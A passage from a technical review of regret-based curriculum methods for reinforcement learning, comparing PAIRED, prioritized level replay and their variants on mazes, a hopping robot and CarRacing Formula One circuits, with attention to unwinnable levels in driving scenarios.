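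The same paper tried to improve PAIRED by adding a bonus for keeping the networks' choices varied and by training the protagonist partly to copy the antagonist. Across five seeds and 12 test mazes, ordinary PAIRED solved 24% of attempts on average, with 27% on Labyrinth and none on Maze. The bonus alone raised the average to 45%, while copying alone lowered it to 18%. Together they raised it to 59%, with 77% on Labyrinth and 26% on Maze. So at least part of PAIRED's poor performance came from how its networks learned, and that part need not count against regret as a goal.

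### The hopping robot

The other experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. The designer's free parameters were extra twisting forces on the robot's joints, which the designer could change at every time step. The designer received only the time as input, not the robot's position. In PAIRED, the protagonist and the antagonist received identical forces.

Dennis and colleagues first trained the robots for 100 rounds without interference. Over the next 300 rounds, they raised the limit on the designer's forces from a tenth of the robot's strength to its full strength. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, the protagonist's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED's designer had the same limit, but the task remained solvable and its protagonist kept earning reward. The PAIRED protagonist also did better than the minimax one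 when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction at test time.

The hopping experiment shows more clearly than the mazes what an unrestrained minimax adversary does. The robot's reward of zero does not quite prove that the adversary made hopping impossible, because a better robot could have coped with the forces and this one never got the chance to learn how. PAIRED can in principle distinguish the two cases, because its designer gets a large reward only when the antagonist copes with the same forces.

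The closest comparison in driving is the work of Ma and colleagues, who limited their adversary to 20% of the car's controls and still had trouble with zero-sum training. The hopping experiment suggests that such a limit might need less careful tuning with a regret-based designer, but it did not test this on a car, where one badly timed push may cause a crash that nobody could recover from.

### When the antagonist fails too

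PAIRED can also make the opposite mistake and leave out levels that the protagonist could win. If neither agent finds the one usable gap at a dense junction, and every failure scores 0, the estimated regret is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as at a blocked exit. The designer then skips a level that the protagonist needs to practise.

The mistake can persist because the antagonist practises only on the levels that the designer builds. If the designer stops building dense junctions, the antagonist may never become good enough to show that they are winnable. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the antagonist stops improving, the designer can no longer train the protagonist. The protagonist then only has to match the antagonist, however weak the antagonist is.

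An experiment by Dennis and colleagues suggests that this can happen from the start. In one version of the maze task, the designer went through the grid and chose what to put in each square. The agents it trained solved mazes with an average route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version in the main experiments. The researchers thought, but did not test separately, that an untrained designer working square by square mostly built impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn anything and the designer received no useful regret. By the same logic, a designer of junctions should start from settings that usually leave a way through.

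Dennis and colleagues tried to remedy this with a stronger antagonist, in two ways. The first used a population of agents and compared the best agent's score with the population's average. The second, Flexible PAIRED, used two agents and treated whichever was doing better as the antagonist. On the hard test mazes, both versions did better than domain randomization and the minimax adversary, but worse than the original PAIRED. The researchers suspected that without a fixed antagonist, the designer no longer had the partner that Theorem 2 assumes.

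Flexible PAIRED did better on another task. Gur and colleagues trained agents to use websites, for example by filling in forms or booking flights, with a designer that assembled the pages. The original PAIRED failed to learn there. One reason was that the two agents scored almost the same early in training, which left regret close to zero. The flexible estimate is

max(R^A, R^P) − (R^A + R^P)/2,

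where R^A and R^P are the two agents' returns. This equals half the distance between the two scores, so it is positive whichever agent is ahead. It is still zero when both agents fail equally.

Gur and colleagues therefore added a second term to the designer's objective. It pushed the designer to put fewer elements on a page while the better agent was scoring badly, and more once that agent began to succeed. The new term improved both the original and the flexible version, and the flexible version then completed more than 80% of some tasks at the easiest test setting. A designer of junctions could remove cars until an agent gets across. That would help at the dense junction, where traffic makes the turn hard, but not where a fallen tree blocks the exit.

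## Replaying high-regret levels instead of learning to build them, 2021

PAIRED's designer has to learn how to build useful levels, and it often learns slowly or settles on a narrow range of them. Prioritized level replay (PLR) has no learned designer. A generator produces levels at random, some of which happen to be useful, and PLR tracks which ones the student should see again. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) developed the method for video games. PLR needs only a simulator that can reload old levels.

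The original method did not measure regret and had no guarantee like PAIRED's. In 2021 a larger group that included Dennis and Jiang added a measure of regret and a similar guarantee. They supported their work with theorems, maze experiments and tests on racing tracks, where replay also did better than random levels.

### One round of replay

At a junction, one round of PLR would run like this:

1. A weighted coin toss selects either a new level or an old one.
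2. For a new level, the generator draws the number of cars, their speeds and so on at random. For an old level, PLR draws a junction from a buffer of stored levels.
3. The student drives the level. In the original version, it learns from the episode in both cases.
4. PLR gives the level a score based on that episode and notes when the episode took place.
5. If the level is new and the buffer is full, the level replaces the stored one that PLR is least likely to replay, provided the new score is higher.

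In the 2021 maze experiments, the buffer held 4,000 levels and half of all episodes were replays. When PLR replays a level, it chooses level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ).

Sᵢ is the level's latest score, Cᵢ is the number of the episode in which the student last played it, and c is the number of episodes so far. The function h turns scores into weights. It is usually 1 divided by the level's rank, so the highest-scoring level gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Lowering the temperature β concentrates replay more on the top-ranked levels. The setting ρ is the share of replays that depends only on how long ago the student last played each level.

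The maze experiments used β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3. With those settings and only three junctions in the buffer, the probabilities might be:

| Stored junction | Rank by score | Episodes since last visit | Probability from score alone | Probability from time alone | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Fast traffic | 2 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
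| Empty | 3 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

PLR includes the time term because scores go out of date. It updates a score only when the student plays the level, so a junction the student failed 10,000 episodes ago may be easy by now. In the video games, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel found gains only when replay took both scores and time into account.

"Prioritized Level Replay" tests its method, PLR, on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, using 200 training levels per game. On levels the students had not seen, average return was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and 10 of the 16 games showed a statistically significant gain. In a harder grid-world task, PLR with 6,000 training levels did better than uniform sampling from about 4 billion. The levels it chose became harder over time, although PLR had no information about difficulty. The method took about 4,000 training updates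 to find this progression.

PLR is still in use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) applies the same formula to choose which stored levels its agent replays.

### Three ways to score an episode

All of PLR's main scores depend on the student's value function V, the network that predicts how much return is still to come. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

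where rₜ is the reward and sₜ is the situation at that step. The error is positive when a step turns out better than the network predicted. A forward sum adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. If γ and λ are both 1, the forward sum is the return the student then collected minus the return the network predicted.

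The original PLR score is the average absolute value of the forward sums. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel reasoned that the network's predictions would be worst on levels at the edge of the student's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On a level far beyond its ability, the student fails every time, the network learns to predict failure, and the score drops.

This score does not correspond to regret, because an unexpectedly bad result raises it as much as an unexpectedly good one. Jiang and colleagues warn that it can bias long-term training towards policies with highly variable results. They propose two replacements. Over an episode of T steps,

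positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

and

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ [R_max − V(sₜ)],

where R_max is the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level. MaxMC is short for maximum Monte Carlo.

Suppose a driver approaches a junction with a predicted return of 0.7. A gap appears and the prediction rises to 0.9. An oncoming car then speeds up, the prediction falls to 0.4, and the driver gets across anyway for a return of 0.8. With no discounting and λ = 1, the calculation is:

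| Moment | Predicted return | Prediction error | Forward sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gap appears | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Oncoming car speeds up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Positive value loss counts the negative sum as 0, which gives (0.1 + 0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.167. The original score counts it as 0.1, which gives 0.2. If the student's best return at this junction is 0.95, MaxMC is (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.55)/3 = 0.283. If 0.95 is also the best possible expected return and the first prediction of 0.7 is accurate, true regret is 0.95 - 0.7 = 0.25.

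Using only the first prediction would give exactly 0.25 here. Jiang and colleagues used that version, R_max − V(s₀), for tasks that give reward throughout the episode, and *PACE* (2026) defines MaxMC this way. It suits driving tasks that reward progress along the route. A car near the end of its route has little reward left to collect, so V(sₜ) is small even for a perfect driver, and averaging R_max − V(sₜ) over every step would make regret look large.

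### How the estimates go wrong

Positive value loss compares the student's predictions with what it then achieves, so it contains little information about what a better driver could do. A beginner that always fails at the dense junction and has learned to predict failure scores 0, although its true regret is 0.85. If it crosses once by luck, the score rises for that episode and drops back after the next failure.

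After the lucky crossing, MaxMC keeps R_max at 0.85 while the predicted return stays close to 0, so the junction's score remains high until the student learns to cross it. Only R_max is independent of the student's current policy, though Jiang and colleagues describe the whole estimate this way. The predicted return still depends on the current policy, as it should, because regret compares the best return with what the student achieves now.

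Because MaxMC uses the student's best return so far, it overestimates regret when results depend on chance, as PAIRED does when it uses the antagonist's best run. If no driver can cross more than half the time, a student that crosses half the time has a best return of 1 and a predicted return of 0.5, so MaxMC stays near 0.5 although true regret is 0. Positive value loss also stays above 0, because every successful crossing beats the prediction.

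Jiang expects both estimates to be generally too low, because a student's record on a level is usually below the best possible result. He adds that both can stay positive for an optimal student if the value network still makes errors. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that the estimates can favour tasks where an agent does badly because of randomness, or miss tasks it could learn from.

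Jiang and colleagues chose between them on practical grounds. They tried both and used MaxMC for mazes and positive value loss for racing tracks.

### Two designers and one bound

Jiang and colleagues describe PLR and PAIRED as versions of one game between a student and at most two designers. A generator makes new levels, and a curator selects old ones for replay.

| Method | Generator | Curator |
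|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random | None |
| PAIRED | Learns to raise regret | None |
| PLR | Random | Replays high-scoring levels |
| REPAIRED | Learns to raise regret | Replays high-regret levels |

Let p be the share of training that comes from the curator. If the curator chooses level θ¹ and the generator chooses θ², the student tries to maximise

p · U(π, θ¹) + (1 − p) · U(π, θ²).

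In PLR, the second term comes from random levels and can lead the student away from the minimax regret policy, because the student may gain more by doing slightly better on many ordinary junctions than by fixing its worst failure.

Corollary 1 in the 2021 paper limits how far this pull can go. It assumes that the curator maximises true regret and that the game has reached a Nash equilibrium. If all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the student's worst regret on any level is at most

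R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p),

where R* is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

The proof compares the student's policy with the best policy for the curator's levels alone. On the full mixture, the student's policy does at least as well as the other policy because the student is at equilibrium. Removing the random levels from the mixture changes either policy's average return by at most (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). So on the curator's levels, the student's average return is at most twice that amount below the other policy's. Because the student's regret is largest on those levels, the same limit applies to its worst-case regret.

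If returns range from 0 to 1, the bound on the extra regret is 1 when p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. When p = 0.9, the bound is 0.2.

The paper uses p in two ways. In the corollary and its proof, p is the weight of the regret-maximising designer, and the bound tightens as p approaches 1. The recommendation that follows, to set p to 0, uses p for the chance of training on a newly generated level. The corollary's displayed inequality also appears to be a misprint. It gives a lower limit on worst-case regret that every policy meets, but the wording and the proof support the upper limit above.

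An example in the paper's appendix shows that this pull can occur. Translated to driving, the example has two hard junctions and a great many ordinary ones, with p = 0.5. Two specialist policies each score 1 at one of the hard junctions and 0 everywhere else. Two compromise policies each score just over 0.5 at one hard junction, 0 at the other, and just over 0.25 at every ordinary junction.

Choosing a specialist by coin toss gives a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But if training is split evenly between the hard junctions and ordinary ones, the specialists average 0.25 and the compromise policies average slightly more, so the student tosses a coin between the compromise policies. Its worst-case regret then rises to almost 0.75. When the same example is built for p = 0.9, the rise is only about 0.05. Both increases are about a quarter of the limit in the corollary.

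### Learning only from replayed levels

Robust PLR removes the pull in the simplest way, by stopping the student from learning on random levels. The student still drives each new level so that PLR can score it, but it updates its network only after replayed episodes. All of its learning then comes from levels the curator chooses, so p is effectively 1 and the extra term in the bound disappears. Jiang and colleagues call it counterintuitive that training on less data should help. In their experiments, half of the student's episodes did not directly contribute to its learning.

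The guarantee still depends on true regret and on training reaching an equilibrium. In practice, the curator uses positive value loss or MaxMC instead of true regret, and in the mazes it made 30% of its replay choices by time since the last visit, regardless of score. The curator can replay only levels the generator has produced, so if random generation never places a usable gap between two fast cars, robust PLR cannot train a driver to use one.

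REPAIRED replaces the random generator with PAIRED's learned designer to try to improve the new levels. This brings back the antagonist, and each of the two drivers gets its own buffer. When the designer builds a new level, both drivers attempt it without learning, and the designer learns from the difference between their returns. In the remaining episodes, each driver trains on a level from its own buffer. Jiang gives a replay rate of 0.95 for the maze runs, so the designer learned from only about one episode in twenty.

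By Corollary 2, the student in REPAIRED plays a minimax regret policy at any Nash equilibrium if both designers maximise true regret. The share p no longer matters because both designers have the same goal. In practice their goals differ slightly, because the generator's reward compares the two drivers, while the curator used MaxMC in the maze and racing experiments.

### Blocked exits without an antagonist

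PLR and robust PLR have no second driver to show whether a junction is winnable, so they rely on the student's own record to avoid unwinnable ones. At a blocked exit where every failure scores 0, a student that has learned what to expect predicts 0 and receives 0. Its forward sums and best return are also 0, so all three scores are 0. The junction goes to the bottom of the ranking, and higher-scoring levels eventually replace it.

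The choice of score matters more while the student is still wrong about the exit. Suppose the driver predicts 0.6 for two steps, then sees the obstruction, predicts 0 and fails. Without discounting, the forward sums are −0.6, −0.6 and 0. The original score is 0.4, so the student could be sent back to the blocked exit because the failure was a surprise. Positive value loss is 0 and MaxMC is −0.4, so both newer scores exclude the level from replay.

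Positive value loss is less reliable when λ is below 1. In a longer episode, suppose the predicted value jumps from 0 to 0.6 because the road looks clear, then falls back to 0 ten steps later when the obstruction comes into view. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the forward sum at the jump counts the later drop at only about 35% of its size. The sum is therefore about 0.6 − 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.39, and the blocked exit gets a positive score. Averaging over the whole episode makes that score small, but repeated mistaken rises would add up. *PACE* argues more generally that errors in the value function and the choice of λ can distort these scores.

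Replay can also score a hard junction the same as a blocked one. A beginner that has never crossed the dense junction has the same record there as at the blocked exit, so both score 0. Mead and colleagues note that positive value loss and MaxMC both tend to score unsolvable levels low, but that in practice this means prioritizing levels the student already solves with high probability.

PAIRED also underestimates regret when the student and the antagonist both fail, and its designer may then stop building dense junctions. A random generator keeps producing them at the same rate, so the student can try them again after improving on easier traffic.

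Robust PLR also adds some protection, because a new blocked exit uses one episode of simulator time but does not change the student's policy unless it scores high enough to enter the buffer.

### Results in mazes

Jiang and colleagues included the replay methods in their 25-block maze experiment, with the same eight test mazes and, except where marked in the table, the same 250 million training steps. They label the results as returns, while Jiang elsewhere labels the same figures as the share of mazes solved.

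| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average over eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Domain randomization | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| REPAIRED | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Both forms of PLR clearly outperformed PAIRED well before 250 million steps, even against the PAIRED agents that Dennis and colleagues had trained for 3 billion. The case for dropping updates on new levels, as robust PLR does, is weaker at equal simulator time. Robust PLR then averaged 0.6 and PLR 0.5, each with a standard error of up to 0.1. Robust PLR's advantage over PLR was statistically significant when both had made the same number of learning updates, which took robust PLR 500 million steps. The robust PLR agent had learned roughly to follow the wall on its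 right, a strategy that works in many mazes it has never seen.

REPAIRED was significantly better than PAIRED but only matched domain randomization on average. Replay worked better with randomly generated levels than with levels from a learned designer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train such a designer. Training was also faster without a designer, taking about 100 hours for the PLR methods.

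The minimax runs provide the most direct evidence on unwinnable levels. Jiang reports that the minimax designer began to produce impossible mazes using only a few blocks, and that its student's actions became more random. Two blocks are enough to seal off a goal in a corner. The mazes PLR selected had longer and longer routes to the goal during training, although the random generator's mazes did not change. Since impossible mazes lower the average route length, this trend suggests that they did not come to make up most of the buffer, though it does not rule out a few.

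The gap between robust PLR (0.6) and the minimax adversary (0.0) reflects more than the advantage of using regret, because the minimax adversary learned to build its mazes while PLR selected from random ones. PAIRED is a closer comparison for the minimax adversary because it also had a learned designer, and the gap between them was 0.2. A cleaner test would have kept the random generator and replayed the mazes with the lowest returns. The experiment did not include this test, but the replay buffer would probably have filled with impossible mazes, since no maze can score below 0.

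The benefit of replay also depended on how good the random levels were. With 50 blocks instead of 25, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps, which left little for a curator to improve. Jiang and colleagues suspect that random search worked in mazes because only a few features of a level strongly affect regret. They expect it to work less well when a designer has many more parameters to set. Random search might therefore suit a junction described by five numbers, but probably not a scenario that sets every car's path second by second.

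Traffic poses another problem for generated levels. Jiang points out that a completely faithful driving simulator would need other drivers of suitable skill, which is what researchers are trying to train. He suggests combining PLR with self-play, in which agents learn by driving among one another.

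## Racing tracks and transfer to Formula One circuits, 2021 to 2025

In the 2021 paper that introduced robust PLR, Jiang and colleagues also used the methods to train a student to drive a simulated car on generated racing tracks. They then tested it, without further training, on the layouts of real Formula One circuits. Later papers reused the tracks and circuits, so this is one of the few driving tasks on which several regret-based methods have comparable scores. The experiments in this section involve driving, but most use one car on an empty track.

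### The car, the track and the score

The task extends CarRacing, a driving game in the OpenAI Gym collection of test problems. Each level is a closed track drawn as a Bézier curve, a smooth line shaped here by up to 12 control points, within set limits on curvature. Domain randomization and PLR place the points at random around the centre of the playing field. PAIRED's designer picks them one at a time from a 10-by-10 grid and cannot reuse a square. Jiang and colleagues also let the designer choose exact coordinates, but it learned more slowly and its choices tended to stay close to random.

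The student receives a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels that shows the car and the nearby track from above. A strip at the bottom shows the student's latest action and score so far. The student outputs three numbers, for steering (from −1 to 1), gas (from 0 to 1) and brake (from 0 to 1), and the simulator repeats each action for eight steps. Because the image covers only part of the track, the student has to react to bends as they come into view.

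The track consists of small tiles. The student earns an equal share of 1,000 points for each new tile it drives over and loses 0.1 points per step, so

return = 1000 × (share of tiles reached) − 0.1 × (number of steps).

A car that completes the lap in 700 steps scores 930, while one that covers half the track before the training limit of 1,000 steps scores 400. Finishing 300 steps sooner adds only 30 points, but missing a tenth of the track loses 100, so the score mostly measures whether the car completes the lap. The reward has no penalty for leaving the playing field, although the episode ends if the car strays too far from the track.

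### Circuits that twelve points cannot draw

The test set, CarRacing-F1, contains 20 layouts, including Monza, Monaco, Silverstone and the Nürburgring. Jiang and colleagues left out the Japanese and Canadian circuits because parts of those tracks overlap. No track with 12 control points can reproduce any of the 20. The F1 layouts also take longer to drive, and the limit is 1,500 steps at Monaco and Monza, 2,000 at Silverstone and 2,500 in China and Bahrain.

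The researchers chose the training settings partly by average return on the Italian, German and Singaporean circuits, which gave the settings an advantage there, although the students never trained on them. Leaving out these three circuits barely changes the results below, with Robust PLR averaging about 525, PLR 395 and domain randomization 340.

### Results after five million steps

Each method trained ten students for 5 million steps, or 40 million simulator steps counting repeated actions. Every student attempted each circuit ten times. The averages over all 20 circuits are reported with standard errors.

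| Training method | 20 circuits | Italy | China | USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 | 132 | −101 | −119 |
| REPAIRED | 293 ± 18 | 371 | 7 | 120 |
| Domain randomization | 341 ± 22 | 461 | 115 | 263 |
| PLR | 408 ± 12 | 588 | 84 | 243 |
| Robust PLR | 534 ± 7 | 625 | 228 | 381 |

Robust PLR's average was significantly higher than every other method's in the table. It had the highest score on each circuit, though in the Netherlands it beat ordinary PLR by only a point (419 to 418). Ordinary PLR was less consistent and scored slightly below domain randomization in China and the USA.

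These results support robust PLR more strongly than the maze results did. In the mazes, it was unclear whether robust PLR outperformed ordinary PLR when both used the same amount of simulator time. In the racing experiments, both used 5 million steps, and robust PLR scored 126 points higher despite learning from only half of them.

Even so, its students were far from mastering the circuits. Their mean score was 534, and the time cost could take off at most 195 points on average because the time limits average 1,950 steps. They therefore reached between 53% and 73% of the tiles on average, and fewer than half on the China circuit.

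Random tracks were a respectable baseline. Jiang and colleagues point out that the agent receives rewards throughout the lap, which makes learning easier than in a maze with a single reward at the goal. Some random tracks also have hairpins or stretches that run close together, as real circuits do. The tracks that robust PLR selected had more sharp turns than the average random track.

It is less clear how much of robust PLR's success came from regret. When choosing racing tracks to replay, it gave 70% of the weight to the time since the student last drove a track and only 30% to the regret estimate. In the mazes, these weights were reversed. The estimate still helped determine which tracks entered the buffer of 8,000. But the experiment did not test a version that replayed stored tracks regardless of their scores, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing high-regret tracks from the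 benefit of seeing tracks again.

Jiang and colleagues also compared each student's lowest return in ten attempts at a circuit. Robust PLR tended to have higher minimum returns than the other methods, including in Russia and the USA. The researchers take this as evidence that it came closer to minimax regret. That inference is reasonable for a single circuit, because the best achievable return is the same for every student, so a higher return means lower regret. But the worst of ten attempts depends partly on luck, and 20 circuits provide little evidence about the worst case over all possible tracks.

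### A rival with far more training

In the same study, Jiang and colleagues tested AttentionAgent, then the strongest published CarRacing agent. Its network attends to selected parts of the image, and its training took 8.2 billion steps across a population of 256 agents. Repeating that training would have taken too much computation, so they tested the network its creators had released. This gave them only one AttentionAgent training run to compare with ten of their own.

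AttentionAgent averaged 477, below robust PLR's 534. Jiang and colleagues report that robust PLR used less than 0.25% as many environment steps in training as AttentionAgent. That figure seems to count only the steps the student learned from, which were half the total. Counting all 40 million simulator steps raises it to about 0.5%.

Robust PLR had the higher average, but each method scored higher on ten of the 20 circuits. AttentionAgent did much better in Monaco (835 to 486) and Italy (798 to 625), but it scored −192 in the USA, close to the −200 a car would score if it reached no new tiles in 2,000 steps. That one circuit accounts for about half of the difference between the averages. Robust PLR was more consistent and needed much less training, but this comparison doesn't show that it produced the better driver on a typical circuit.

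### Why racing says little about unwinnable levels

Jiang and colleagues ran a minimax adversary only in the mazes, not on the racing tracks, so the main racing results do not test the central comparison of regret and minimax.

Adding one might not have settled much. Almost any closed track that satisfies the curvature limits can be driven, so an adversary has no equivalent of the blocked exit. And if a very good driver can finish every track in 500 to 1,000 steps, the best achievable returns all lie between 900 and 950. Regret is then

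regret ≈ 925 − student's return,

give or take 25 points. The track with the highest regret is almost always the one with the lowest return, which is also the minimax adversary's choice. Unlike an open junction and a blocked one, these tracks hardly differ in their best achievable score, so two designers with perfect information would behave nearly alike.

The circuits test transfer to new track shapes. A student that has learned to steer through bends made from 12 points has to drive longer tracks with unfamiliar combinations of bends. It never has to yield, judge a gap or react to someone crossing its path. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods cannot be expected to prepare a student for conditions outside the range of the free parameters. Here the designer can change only the shape of the track, so it cannot teach the student to wait for a pedestrian.

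### How PAIRED's tracks became too simple

PAIRED's average of 19 is the most surprising result in the table, since impossible tracks can't explain it. The tracks its designer made became simpler, so excessive difficulty can't explain it either.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* reports that, during training, the designer first found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much less complex. The antagonist kept doing well, while the protagonist's returns levelled off. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks, although the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm and tracks.

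Some invented returns show why simple tracks were attractive to the designer.

| Track | Best possible | Antagonist | Protagonist | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 940 | 900 | 100 | 840 | 800 |
| Full of hairpins | 910 | 500 | 50 | 860 | 450 |

True regret is slightly higher on the track with hairpins. But the antagonist has not mastered hairpins, so the regret estimate there is far too low, and the designer gets a much higher reward for generating circular tracks. That reward falls only if the protagonist learns to drive the circular tracks.

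Easy tracks usually suit beginners, and the designer correctly identified them as tracks where this student had much to learn. Training failed because the student did not learn from them. PAIRED's guarantees apply only at an equilibrium, and these students were far from one. Avoiding unwinnable levels is therefore not enough to train a good driver.

REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED, raised the average from 19 to 293. The improvement was statistically significant, but REPAIRED's students still did worse than those trained on random tracks.

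### Entropy, copying and a different kind of search

The 2023 paper tried three repairs. One was the bonus for varied choices that also helped PAIRED in the mazes, known as an entropy bonus. For a network that gives its possible choices probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is about 4.6 if the designer is equally likely to place its next control point in any of the 100 grid squares, and 0 if it always picks the same square. The researchers also gave both drivers the bonus, to encourage them to keep trying different actions.

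Another repair added a penalty, at every tenth update, for differences between the two drivers' action probabilities. In one-way copying, the penalty applied only to the protagonist, so it learned to copy the antagonist. In two-way copying, it applied to both drivers, so each learned to copy the other.

The researchers tested these two repairs on the Formula One circuits, with ten training runs for each version.

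| Training method | 20 circuits | China | USA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | −101 | −119 |
| One-way copying | 129 | −68 | 29 |
| Two-way copying | 220 | 117 | 185 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 113 | 294 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 180 | 325 |
| Robust PLR | 531 | 228 | 381 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 512 | 668 |

PAIRED's average score is 19 in the 2021 results and 26 in the later ones, while robust PLR's changes from 534 to 531. The scores on individual circuits are the same in both sets of results, and averaging them gives the later figures.

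The entropy bonus alone raised PAIRED's average by more than 470 points. The tracks also became more complex during training, with sharper turns. The 2021 collapse was therefore not an unavoidable result of rewarding a designer for regret. Because the designer and both drivers received the bonus, the result does not show which of the three networks had been limiting training.

Two-way copying added 143 points on top of the bonus. The resulting students outscored robust PLR on 19 of the 20 circuits, losing only in Mexico (697 to 712). They more than doubled its score in China and beat it by nearly 300 points in the USA. With an average score of 641, they still reached no more than about 84% of the tiles on average.

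The results for one-way copying are harder to explain. Combined with the bonus, it scored 386, compared with 498 for the bonus alone. In the 25-block mazes, however, the same combination was the best version of PAIRED. The researchers suggest that the protagonist and antagonist were already doing about equally well in those mazes, so the antagonist had no need to copy the protagonist. Anyone using PAIRED for a new driving task would probably have to test both kinds of copying again.

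The repaired version of PAIRED drives better, but the original theorem no longer covers it as it stands. The proof assumes that the antagonist tries to maximise regret, whereas two-way copying makes the antagonist behave more like the protagonist and so tends to shrink the gap between them.

The third repair replaced the learned designer with evolutionary search. A program randomly changed stored levels and kept the ones that produced a large difference between the two drivers' scores. The paper reports no racing result for this version. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, agents trained this way solved 50% of attempts on average, close to the 52% for PAIRED with the entropy bonus and well above the 21% for ordinary PAIRED.

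Jiang and colleagues suggested in 2021 that reinforcement learning might be a poor way to train a designer. The repaired PAIRED weakens that suggestion for racing, since its learned designer eventually beat selection from random tracks by 110 points. However, PAIRED took about 24 hours to run 5 million steps in the 2021 experiments, compared with 18 for PLR, and the repairs added several settings to tune. The researchers again tuned these settings on the German, Italian and Singaporean circuits. Without those three circuits, the repaired version still averages about 639, compared with 525 for robust PLR.

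### Choosing tracks that differ from one another

A buffer of tracks ranked by regret can fill up with near copies. If a student struggles with hairpins, ten almost identical hairpin tracks may all score highly, although practising on one would teach it most of what the others could. To avoid this, *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) introduced DIPLR, which extends robust PLR with a measure of how much tracks differ from one another.

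DIPLR compares tracks by what the student sees and does on them, rather than by their control points. It samples the student's situations and actions on two tracks and calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of samples, which is how far the samples in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other. A track's diversity score is its distance from the most similar track in the buffer, so if the student sees and does nearly the same things on both, the score is close to 0 even if the tracks look quite different on a map.

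The chance of replaying a track then combines two rankings:

P = ρ × P(diversity) + (1 − ρ) × P(regret),

where ρ sets the balance between them. Setting ρ to 1 ignores regret altogether, and Li and colleagues tested that version too.

The student agents trained for about 5.5 million steps, with ten runs per method, and were tested on an ordinary CarRacing track and three Formula One circuits. DIPLR had the best combined score and learned quickly. Robust PLR and domain randomization came close to the best results on the ordinary track and in Italy, which left little room for improvement there. The results are published as plots, with scores rescaled so that 200 points count as 0 and 800 as 1, which makes it hard to compare DIPLR with the averages for all 20 circuits.

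Li and colleagues conclude from tests on racing, mazes and a walking robot that diversity alone helped more than regret alone, and that combining the two worked best. This counts against a strong claim about regret. If a designer can train a good racing driver by choosing varied tracks, some of the benefit credited to high-regret replay may come from variety.

A junction would be a harder test for the version without regret. A junction with a blocked exit might enter the buffer because it looks very different from every other stored junction, and a pure diversity score wouldn't show that it is useless for training. Further blocked junctions probably wouldn't take over the buffer, since the car ends up standing still at all of them and they would look much like the first. Racing tracks don't expose the weakness of scoring by diversity alone because the student can learn from almost any unusual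 track.

DIPLR also needs more simulation. In the published algorithm, the current student drives every stored track again after each round to keep the distances up to date. With a large buffer, or a slow simulator with heavy traffic, this could take more compute than training the student.

Li, Li and Varakantham (2023), in *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design*, combined diversity with a learned designer. Their method, MBeDED, has no separate antagonist. Instead, it compares the student with a copy of itself from just before its latest update:

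estimated regret = current student's return − previous student's return.

Despite its name, this quantity measures recent progress. If a student's score rises from 300 to 320 on a winding track and stays at 900 on a round one, the designer earns 20 for the first and 0 for the second. Like PAIRED's estimate, the measure gives 0 both to a level whose exit is blocked and to a winnable level that is still too hard for the student. Ordinary variation between laps can also hide small gains.

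MBeDED stores levels that look different to the student and chooses among them by diversity and positive value loss. Li and colleagues tested it with five runs per method on the ordinary track and the Italian and German circuits. They report that it either reduced PAIRED's collapse or clearly outperformed the other methods, again showing curves instead of a table of scores. Their baselines included a minimax adversary, and they show example tracks it built, but they give no score for it when discussing the racing results. The comparison missing in 2021 is therefore still unavailable in usable form.

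### A second car and hidden ice

MAESTRO, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, brings racing a little closer to road conditions. It is designed for two-player games, including races between two cars. It chooses the track and opponent together, because a track that is easy against a slow rival may be hard against a fast one. The opponents are earlier versions of the student.

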